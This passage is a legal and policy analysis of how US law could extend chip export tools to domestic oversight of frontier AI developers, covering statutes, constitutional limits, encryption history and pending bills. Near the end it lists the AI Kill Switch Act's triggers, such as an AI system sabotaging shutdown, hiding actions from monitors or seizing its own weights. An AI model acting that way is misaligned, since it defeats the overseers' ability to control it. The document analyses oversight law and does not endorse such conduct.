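The Defense Production Act (DPA) applies whether or not chips leave the country. Section 705 lets the President obtain reports, require records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from "any person", as far as is necessary to administer the act. It specifically allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS used this power for its 2024 survey of AI developers.

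Most of the DPA is temporary, including section 705. Congress set it to expire on 30 September 2025, so the government can rely on it now only if a later extension is still in force. The section's powers might outlast a lapse, because it gives them to the President while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But a company could argue that the expiry clause covers section 705 along with the rest of its title, so the two-year extension would lapse too. BIS would be unwise to rely on that extension for a permanent reporting system.

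An older dispute is whether the DPA covers AI safety at all. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the government can argue that it needs to know which models could attack a power grid and which ones the armed forces could trust. The counterargument is that Congress wanted to know whether industry could make enough of what the country needed, and that asking an AI company every quarter whether its model has tried to copy itself is quite different from asking a steel company how many tons it can produce.

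A one-off survey is easier to defend than the quarterly reports BIS proposed in 2024, and questions about chips are easier to defend than questions about a model's behaviour. The government could plausibly ask every large data centre how many advanced chips it has, since chips are an industrial resource in the ordinary sense. The survey would produce a usable list of large clusters, but the list would not be continuously updated.

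Section 705 does not let the government order a safety test or stop a training run. A person who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer, though the prison sentence would presumably matter more to its executives.

### Emergency powers and foreign technology

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President regulate a wide range of transactions after declaring a national emergency. Presidents used it for years to keep the EAR in force, until ECRA became the regulations' main legal basis. It also supports the 2021 order behind the proposed identity checks on cloud customers. Its text would suit a chip registry well, because it lets the President investigate or prohibit the "use" or "holding" of property and require people to keep and hand over records.

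An emergency declared under IEEPA must concern a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and the statute's normal powers apply to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A government lawyer could find a foreign interest in some frontier developers, since OpenAI and xAI have both taken money from Emirati investors, but it is less clear that an investor's shares give it an interest in each of the company's chips. Chinese theft of model weights would qualify as a foreign threat, so IEEPA might support security requirements for data centres. An American model that attacks an American company because of a mistake in its training would not qualify, because that threat is domestic.

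In February 2026, the Supreme Court made it riskier to stretch IEEPA to cover chips that never leave the country. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held 6–3 that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The decision does not affect sanctions and record-keeping, because the statute provides for them. But it shows that a majority of the justices will not read "regulate" to authorize a major policy that Congress didn't mention, even when the President has declared an emergency.

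Commerce also uses IEEPA to control foreign technology in American networks. It can block or set conditions on transactions involving communications technology from suppliers that a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, owns, controls or directs. Commerce used this authority to issue its rule on internet-connected cars. It could also use it to keep Chinese networking equipment out of frontier data centres or to restrict Chinese AI models in sensitive American systems, but not to examine an American developer's own model running on American chips.

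The programme may be losing importance anyway. In *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, the lawyer Peter Jeydel writes that a series of Federal Communications Commission rules raises serious questions about the purpose and future of the Commerce office that runs the programme.

### How courts would review a stretched statute

Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges can still give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency adopted it early and has kept it. On remote access, the 2009 view is the one with that history.

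The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. It requires an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance to point to clear permission from Congress. The Supreme Court set it out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, and in the tariff case three of the six justices in the majority also relied on it. Licensing frontier training would affect companies that plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so a court would be very unlikely to treat the question as minor. A reporting duty would be a smaller claim of power and might survive. Some justices think the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs, which could help the remote-access rule but not a purely domestic one.

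Export rules are unusually protected from this kind of review. *Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. ECRA exempts BIS's work from the APA's main rulemaking requirements and from its judicial review provisions. BIS often invites comments, but it doesn't have to wait for them. The remote-access rule took effect three days after BIS released it on 16 November.

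Companies can still bring constitutional claims or argue that BIS has acted entirely outside its powers. The second argument rarely succeeds, and the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). A company that BIS tries to punish has better protection, because ECRA gives it a formal hearing before a civil penalty, and a defendant in a criminal case can ask the court to interpret the statute.

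If the government issued similar rules under an ordinary domestic statute, it would lose most of these advantages. It would usually have to publish a proposal, consider the comments and explain its final choices. In an emergency, the APA lets an agency skip the comment period if it has good cause. A developer could also ask a court to strike the rule down as arbitrary. The government would also lose "is informed" letters, in which BIS tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. A domestic agency could send a similar order only if Congress had allowed it, and the developer could normally challenge the order in court.

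The slower procedure would help oversight by making a domestic reporting rule harder to repeal. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and abandoned it in May 2025 with a press release. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that Senator Warren asked GAO that November to decide whether the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules. To repeal a domestic reporting rule under the APA, a new administration would normally have to propose the repeal and defend its reasons. It could still neglect enforcement, which courts seldom correct, but developers would know that the duty remained in law and that a later administration could enforce it.

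### A short authorising statute

Congress could bring domestic chips under ECRA by deleting the word "foreign" from the definition of an in-country transfer, but this would be a mistake. The definition applies to everything on the control list, so a university that lent a controlled laser to another department might need to check whether the loan required a licence. The change would also extend ECRA's exemption from judicial review to the regulation of American companies at home.

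A separate statute could be only a few pages long. It would need to settle the following points:

1. **Who is covered.** The duties should apply to anyone who owns, operates or rents a cluster above a stated TPP in the United States, and to anyone who trains a model above a stated number of operations. The agency should be able to change both figures by rule.
2. **What they report.** The statute should name the subjects, including the location and users of the chips, planned training runs, test results and safeguards. Serious incidents need a deadline in hours.
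3. **How officials check.** They need power to inspect sites and training records, and to compare them with chipmakers' sales records.
4. **Who sees the information.** BIS and CAISI should be able to share both domestic reports and export files for the purpose of AI safety, with penalties for leaks.
5. **What happens to a company that lies or refuses.** Fines should depend on the company's revenue or the cost of the cluster, since there may be no export transaction to value.
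6. **How companies can object.** The APA should apply, and an emergency order should expire after a short period unless the agency justifies it through the normal procedure.
7. **Whether the agency can intervene.** If Congress wants officials to require a test, delay a training run or shut down a cluster, the statute has to say so in those words.

Vague drafting would do the most damage to the power to stop a training run. If a statute gave an agency only a general power to "take necessary measures for AI safety", a developer could argue that Congress never meant to let the agency stop a company from training a model. A sentence such as "The Secretary may order a covered developer to suspend a training run for up to 30 days", with conditions attached, would be much less open to that argument. Even if Congress left this power out, the rest of the statute would still give officials a legal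 right to information they can now get only through voluntary agreements, if at all.

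## Constitutional limits and the encryption precedent

A clear statute would give officials authority over domestic chips, but the Constitution would still limit how they used that authority. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, the First protects speech, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for private property it takes. No court appears to have ruled on the monitoring of AI compute, so lawyers must argue from cases about banks, phones, hotels and lobster boats. Under those cases, the government can fairly safely ask how many chips a company has, but it would have much more trouble defending a demand to read what is on them.

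### Records held by cloud providers

A government demand for information is a search if it intrudes on a "reasonable expectation of privacy", and police then normally need a warrant. Under the "third-party doctrine", people usually lose that protection for information they give to someone else. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a 1976 case behind the doctrine, in which the Supreme Court held that a customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his bank's records. Three years later, the Court said the same about the phone numbers a person dials.

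In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the doctrine to a phone company's records of where a customer's phone had been over seven days. *Chatrie v. United States* went further in June 2026. Police investigating a robbery had obtained up to two hours of phone locations from Google, and six justices agreed that this was a search. The majority distinguished location records, which can expose a person's family life, politics and religion, from phone numbers and bank records. It compared location data to the emails and photographs that users regard as their own even though Google stores them.

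A cloud provider's bill for chips looks much more like a bank record. In *Compute Monitoring*, a law journal article written before *Chatrie*, Lu (2025) predicts that courts will protect the encrypted data that customers store but not usage figures. The comparison with emails strengthens the prediction about stored data. According to CyberScoop, Justice Gorsuch reached the same result as the majority by treating the location data as the user's property. Under his approach, a developer could claim the model weights it keeps on Amazon's servers as its own "papers" or "effects", but could hardly claim Amazon's invoices.

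The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, but a company that searches on the government's orders can become its agent. Online platforms must report any child sexual abuse material they find, and appeals courts have upheld this duty because the law doesn't make platforms look for it. One court, quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". Lu thinks the 2024 proposal for cloud providers would have been allowed under this distinction, since a provider had to report a foreign customer's training run only if it knew about it. A law that made providers open customers' files to find out what they were training probably wouldn't be allowed, so the government couldn't easily use one to fill the gaps in what providers know.

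### Inspecting a data centre

The leading case on business records is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 5–4 because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before being penalized for refusing it. The Court did not question the duty to keep the registers.

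Congress could satisfy *Patel* fairly easily. An inspector would serve a written demand for training records, and the developer would have a few days to object before a judge. The developer couldn't hide a cluster of 100,000 chips in that time, but it could delete the logs. The Court said that officers who suspected tampering could guard a hotel's register until the hearing.

Inspectors generally need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter a building. But a judge can issue a warrant for a regulatory inspection under a neutral plan, without evidence that the owner has broken the law. Shavit's proposal to inspect randomly chosen chips would suit such a plan well.

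In a "closely regulated" industry, inspectors may not need a warrant. The *Patel* majority said the Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Even in these, warrantless inspections must serve a substantial government interest, be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and follow rules that limit the inspectors' discretion.

Lower courts have treated other industries as closely regulated, but they don't do so automatically. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a Kansas kennel owner challenged warrantless inspections, and a federal appeals court sent the case back to determine whether his business was closely regulated. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the relevant factors include the industry's history of warrantless inspections, how extensively the state regulates it and whether other jurisdictions do the same.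 Frontier AI would have a weak case on all three today. Congress could write extensive rules, and the danger from a bad model is a serious argument for treating the industry as closely regulated, but a new statute can't create a history of warrantless inspections. A careful drafter would therefore provide for warrants and hearings.

### Continuous signals from a company's own chips

The closest case on continuous signals concerns a Maine rule that requires lobstermen to install electronic trackers and share their location data whenever their boats are in the water. In November 2025 the federal appeals court in Boston upheld the rule as a reasonable search of a closely regulated industry (Environmental Law Reporter, *Thompson v. Wilson*, 2025). The trackers report at least once a minute, even when the owner is using the boat for pleasure, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Maine lobsterman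 asks Supreme Court to hear legal challenge*. The foundation represents the lobsterman, who has asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

A chip's location reveals far less than a boat's, because a chip sits in a rack for years and its location doesn't show when someone visits a doctor or a church. A developer would find it hard to argue that a daily signal from a chip in Memphis intrudes on anyone's private life, although it could argue that the signals disclose its business plans.

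But the Maine ruling is weaker support for chip tracking than it first appears. Casemine notes that the fishermen conceded that their industry was closely regulated, and an AI company would dispute that about its own industry. Maine conceded that the tracking was a search. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could copy the decision to impose permanent tracking without a judge's oversight. A company could also rely on *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the Court held that attaching a GPS device to a car was a search because police had physically intruded on someone's property. It is an open question whether software that the law makes a company install on its own servers counts as such an intrusion.

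A periodic signed report would be legally safer than a live signal. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the requirement that banks report large cash transactions. Since 1950 it has also let agencies demand corporate records that are relevant to a lawful inquiry, as long as the demand is not too vague or burdensome. A twice-yearly chip count like the one in the Diffusion Rule would therefore carry little legal risk.

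### Compelled reports and compelled code

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to require people to speak. Courts normally judge such requirements strictly, but *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) created a more lenient test for commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu expects requirements to report a customer's identity, or the date and size of a training run, to pass this test. She is more doubtful about a requirement to assess whether a model could be used for malicious purposes, because that calls for an opinion.

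This is still a prediction, since *Zauderer* was about advertising, not confidential reports to a regulator. But the distinction between fact and judgment is useful for drafting. "The model completed 14 of the 20 tasks in this test" is a fact, while "The model is dangerous" is a judgment that CAISI's researchers could make themselves from the developer's results.

Making a company write software raises a harder problem. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to help it get past the security of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected that the government was forcing it to write code and therefore to speak. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) points out that the courts never settled whether the government could compel that kind of help, because the FBI found another way into the phone.

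Lu argues that an order to build a way around cloud encryption would be unconstitutional because it would make providers contradict their own privacy promises and would expose far more data than the government needs. Other scholars reply that purely functional code is not speech. Their view seems to fit a location check better, because firmware that responds to a timing signal expresses little more than a car's seat-belt alarm does and doesn't break any promise to keep customers' data secret.

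The case for chip firmware depends on what it collects. Bernabei and colleagues would limit it to a few critical items, such as snapshots of the model's weights or whether a training run has passed a threshold. The threshold check reveals only a yes or no, but the snapshots could give the government a developer's most valuable secret, unless the chip released only a fingerprint of the weights, as in Shavit's design.

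### Whether training and publishing a model are speech

The leading cases on computer code come from the dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle without an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that his source code, the version people read and write, was protected speech. It ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no court reviewing their decisions. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor sued because he wanted to post encryption code online. Another appeals court agreed that source code is protected but said that judges should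 also consider what the code does.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply these rulings to AI and think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are billions of numbers that instruct a machine. Critics can reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so its functional parts are hard to separate from its expressive ones. The distinction between algorithms and weights is plausible, but no court has adopted it.

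A cap on training compute would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing, because it applies regardless of what the model outputs. Courts usually uphold such rules if they serve an important purpose and don't restrict much more speech than necessary. Requiring a licence to publish weights would be riskier, but Mark and Scher expect even that to survive if it includes the procedures the Supreme Court described in a 1965 film-censorship case: a short deadline, prompt review by a judge, and a duty on the government to justify any refusal. The Bernstein panel's objections would apply with some force to a domestic publishing licence under ECRA, which exempts BIS from ordinary judicial review.

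Keeping AI research secret would be harder still. Mark and Scher note that the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

### Trade secrets

A developer's reports might reveal trade secrets, such as its training methods, security arrangements and the size of its next model. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data on its pesticides, and the agency could disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

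The result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that promise could amount to taking property. When Monsanto submitted data after Congress changed the law in 1978, it knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its pesticides. Even when the government does take a trade secret, the usual remedy is compensation, and the company generally can't block the disclosure.

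A confidential compute report to BIS is therefore unlikely to be a taking, and neither is sharing it with CAISI if the statute says in advance that it may be shared. Publishing the report, or giving one developer's safety techniques to another, would be riskier. Congress could try to make disclosure a condition of training a frontier model, but in a 2015 case about raisins the Court said that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit the government can trade for property. It distinguished *Monsanto*, which involved pesticides, as a case about hazardous substances. The government would therefore want to show that a frontier model is more like a hazardous substance than an ordinary product.

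Mark and Scher add that the law should define when a developer becomes legally entitled to develop a model, because from that point the government would have to give the developer a fair procedure before taking the entitlement away.

### Export controls on encryption

For much of the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion keys of that length, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 workstations to break one used by Netscape's web browser in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so nobody could have broken the 128-bit keys in Netscape's American version that way.

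American law allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength at home, but export rules limited the strength of what they could sell abroad. Making two versions was expensive, so some companies sold only the weaker one. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government, concluded that the export rules had reduced the supply of strong encryption inside the United States.

Critics suspected that this was partly the purpose, and the government's next step supports that suspicion. At the end of 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department's export bureau, now BIS. The bureau let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority obtain the keys. Companies would have had good commercial reasons to sell the same products to Americans.

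### The Clipper chip

The government had already tried a more direct approach. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials listen with legal authorisation. It worked in four steps:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. Two government agencies each held one part of the key, and neither part was any use alone.
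2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary 80-bit key to encrypt the conversation.
3. The chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key, added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, and sent the result with the call. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was valid.
4. Officials tapping the line could read the serial number, collect both parts of the permanent key, recover the temporary key and listen.

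The encryption method was secret, and using the chip was voluntary. The government hoped to create a market by buying Clipper phones itself and making them easy to export.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the checksum was too short. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could keep generating random data until the chip accepted it. On the prototype he tested, each attempt took about 38 milliseconds, so success took 42 minutes on average. The user would then have the government's strong encryption, while the data sent for officials would be worthless. The method was too slow for most phone calls but practical for email.

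Few people bought Clipper phones, and the project had effectively failed by 1996. Foreign customers had little reason to want a device whose keys the American government held. The export controls lasted longer, but strong encryption software was already available for free around the world, American companies were losing sales, and online shopping needed better security. In 1998 a purpose-built machine broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. The Bernstein ruling added legal pressure the following year. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, and lifted most restrictions on published source code.

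### How far the comparison holds

The closest similarity between the chip and encryption cases is that chipmakers, like software companies, prefer to sell one product everywhere. A feature that BIS requires in exported chips may therefore end up in chips sold in the United States, even if no domestic law requires it. The export bureau has used this kind of leverage before, in the 1996 offer on key recovery.

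Foreign buyers also feared backdoors then, as some do now. Blaze's discovery shows why a government's assurances may not be enough, since a small weakness let users benefit from the chip while escaping oversight. An owner who extracted a chip's signing key could similarly defeat a location check, so outside researchers should be able to test the check before the government relies on it.

In other respects, chips are much easier to control than encryption software. A chip such as the H100 has to be physically shipped, while anyone can copy a program for free. Supporters of the encryption program PGP even exported its source code as a printed book. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so buyers who dislike a security feature have fewer alternatives than buyers of encryption products had in the 1990s.

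The simplest tools also intrude less on privacy than the Clipper chip, which was designed to let officials listen to private conversations. A timing signal reveals nothing about the data on a chip. Operating licences and training logs are closer to Clipper, because officials could use them to shut down data centres or learn a developer's secrets.

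## Who supports and who opposes turning the tools inward

Most of the domestic tools described so far would need new legislation. Members of both parties have voted repeatedly for tighter controls on chips that could reach China. Bills to regulate American frontier developers also have sponsors in both parties, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026.

### Why chip controls get votes

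The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. A month later, it voted 44–0 to give the government ten years to bring cases over export violations (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). Republicans have even defied the White House on chips. In January, the committee voted 42–2 for a bill requiring licences for certain AI chips, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

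President Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements for American developers. He revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for review. In September he spoke against slowing AI development, and the White House reached a voluntary accord with leading AI companies that same month.

Congress has argued mostly about whether states may regulate AI. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, and a later attempt to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Nearly every Republican senator therefore voted to let states keep regulating AI companies, though the vote created no federal duties for those companies.

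One reason for the difference is that supporters of chip controls present them as a way to win a race. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Chip Security Act was about "winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). The same argument counts against domestic rules if members of Congress think those rules would slow American companies. Requiring companies to report chips or test results would hardly slow them, but a power to stop a training run could.

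Domestic bills also face more procedural obstacles. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that a bipartisan AI package written in June would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into eleven bills. Any federal rule for developers also raises the question of whether it should override state laws. Export controls avoid that dispute because states don't run them.

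Voters are less divided than this record suggests. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey shows support for regulation in general, and people who want companies to test their models may have no opinion on chip registries.

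### An export control on an American developer

The Trump administration has already used export controls against an American frontier developer, forcing Anthropic to remove public access to its Mythos model in June 2026 (Lau, Frame and Lennett 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The sponsors of a later House bill said the Commerce Department had acted because of the advanced cyber capabilities of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*). The administration lifted the controls around the beginning of July (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

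Commerce restricted finished models in this case, so it didn't need a chip registry or a list of cloud customers. But the episode makes it harder to argue that export controls affect only foreigners. It also suggests that an administration opposed to AI regulation will intervene forcefully at home when it sees a threat to national security. A developer that loses access to its market for several weeks might reasonably prefer a permanent rule with published conditions.

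### Promises about surveillance

Supporters of location checks promised that the checks would not become government surveillance. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns on AI safety, argues that companies would prove where their chips were without the government tracking them. The fund's fact sheet on the bill says that there would be "no real-time data feed to agencies", that companies would keep the data unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and that the checks would show where chips are but not what they compute. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner made a similar case to conservatives, saying companies would have to report possible diversions but would keep control of proprietary information.

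Some of these promises are stronger than the legislation. The fact sheet says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but Huizenga's June text merely does not require them. His text also lets Commerce keep a record of chip locations and users, which could give the government much more information than occasional reports of smuggling.

Using the tools domestically would break these promises to different degrees. A twice-yearly count of chips at large American sites would reveal nothing about the computations, but it would give the government regular data. Training logs and power monitors would break the promises to a greater degree, because they are meant to show what the chips are doing.

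Opponents could also point out that researchers had proposed regulating AI through chips, including inside the United States, before Huizenga introduced his bill in 2025. This doesn't show that the sponsors had a hidden plan. But if Commerce used the Act's record-keeping power to start a domestic registry, members who had relied on the assurances would have good reason to feel misled.

### The dispute over back doors

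Foreign suspicion of American chips predates any domestic use of these tools. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, had back doors. Nvidia denied it and published a statement promising that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware.

Two weeks later CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, warned that the Chip Security Act could let an American agency monitor and even disable hardware abroad. CGTN compared the bill to the Clipper chip and to PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed.

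China's government wants its companies to use Chinese chips, so it has an interest in making American ones look unsafe. The CAIS Action Fund's fact sheet also rejects the Clipper comparison, partly because software can check a chip's location without special hardware.

But some proposals would make the Chinese warning more accurate. The fact sheet quotes Nvidia's argument that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." That description fits a location check that an owner chooses to run, but not the kind of operating licence Representative Bill Foster plans to propose.

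American industry worries about the commercial effects of a tracking mandate. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include chip, software and cloud companies, calls foreign concerns about American technology "unfounded" but thinks a mandate would strengthen them. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free". He also objects to an earlier version of the bill that raised the possibility of checking what chips compute. Huizenga's June text leaves out that possibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the location feature could make chips less secure.

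A domestic reporting duty would probably do little further damage to foreign trust, because it would not change the chips sold abroad. It might even reassure some foreign buyers that the United States was willing to accept the same burden it imposed on them. Firmware that counted operations or stopped a chip without a licence would damage trust much more, because chips sold abroad might contain the same firmware.

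Allies may care more about inconsistent US policy than about any particular tool. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's changes of direction make it hard for partners to plan, and advises them to be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control. It still supports compute thresholds and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, provided that allies coordinate them.

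### Whether domestic use would split the coalition

The Chip Security Act's supporters agree on China but may not agree on how to regulate American companies. *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by the national-security advocacy group FDD Action, bases its case on smuggling and calls chips the "crown jewel of American innovation". It lists Republican Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas as the lead Senate sponsor and Democratic Representative Ted Lieu of California as an original House cosponsor. Lieu has since written a bill that would let the government shut down American AI systems.

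Some Republicans might have opposed new Commerce Department mandates in other circumstances. Legis1 suggests they accepted this one partly because its supporters linked it to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which recommended location verification. That reason wouldn't lead them to support a domestic registry.

The coalition is therefore a poor basis for domestic oversight, but a separate domestic bill probably wouldn't destroy it. The Chip Security Act is likely to become law before Congress votes on any such bill, and Republicans who worry about Chinese smuggling would still want the Act enforced. Quietly extending the Act to domestic oversight by regulation would be riskier, because BIS depends on both parties for its budget and for future changes to the law.

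The best reply to fears of mass surveillance is that frontier oversight would cover very few companies. Hendrix reports that the June package's main safety duties would have applied to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Asking these companies to report their largest clusters is far less intrusive than tracking every chip, but this reply works only if the revenue threshold stays high.

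### What companies and campaigners want

Chipmakers have been the most consistent opponents of tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That claim is harder to defend now that Nvidia has its own location software.

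A group can oppose chip tracking and still support other regulation. ITI would rather Congress give BIS more money and staff than make companies track exported chips, but it supported the June package, which included audits of large frontier developers. The package would also have overridden some state laws for three years, which companies wanted.

OpenAI has made a similar offer in a blueprint summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The company proposed writing the main state rules for frontier developers into federal law and then barring states from adding their own. It also wanted a stronger CAISI to evaluate frontier models. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. These positions suggest that parts of the industry accept some binding rules, though neither amounts to support for a chip registry.

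AI companies have also spent heavily against state regulation. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that leading companies launched political committees, and that the most prominent, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million to oppose state AI rules and support friendly candidates. Some developers may support a federal law mainly to replace state laws.

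Libertarians are more sceptical of federal power in any form. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that a government shutdown power was more likely to cause new problems than to stop a cyberattack quickly. He also warned that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The Cato Institute's objection to tracking lobster boats is closer to a civil-liberties argument against chip monitoring, at least where chips send signals continuously.

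AI safety organisations support both chip checks and direct regulation, but they disagree with the industry about state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told ArcaMax that the June package did not do enough to justify overriding those laws. Others want tougher chip checks. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who reports having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections might be predictable enough for owners to move evidence beforehand.

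### State laws for frontier developers

States have started regulating developers without using export tools. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 after vetoing the broader SB 1047, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

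New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three with the June package. According to the comparison, the federal draft added a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer, which would have exempted some companies that the state laws cover.

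These laws depend largely on companies to identify themselves. Well-known developers will do so, but a state official has no simple way to find a new company that has crossed 10^26 operations without telling anyone. With cloud providers' records or a chip registry, the official would at least know whom to ask.

### Federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require developers nationwide to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks and report safety incidents. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive the reports, register developers and license private auditors. BIS and CAISI are also in the Commerce Department, so it would be easier to combine safety reports with chip records if Congress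 allowed it.

Training compute alone would determine which developers are in the lowest tier. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, this closes a gap in the June draft, which would have let a well-funded company with no revenue train a frontier model without any duties. Higher tiers would be based on revenue or spending on AI development. The top tier, roughly five companies, would have to hire an independent auditor for ongoing assessments.

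The duties would begin on the day a developer crossed the compute threshold, so accurate records of chip use would help establish when that happened. The under secretary could raise the thresholds by rule, which would keep the law focused on the largest developers as chips improved but wouldn't help catch a dangerous model that needed less compute.

The AI Kill Switch Act, by Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

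That cost test is in effect a compute threshold. Training with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, so it would cost more than $100 million at any price above about $1.43 per H100-hour. If cloud prices fell, the same amount of computing might no longer qualify. Cloud bills would be useful evidence of how much computing a developer had used and what it would have cost.

Homeland Security could act if a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitors or gained unauthorised access to its own weights, among other triggers. Unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also allow it to act. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials could start by ordering a company to limit access, reduce the system's computing power or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials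 could check compliance through audits and site inspections. Penalties for defying an emergency order would reach $20 million a day.

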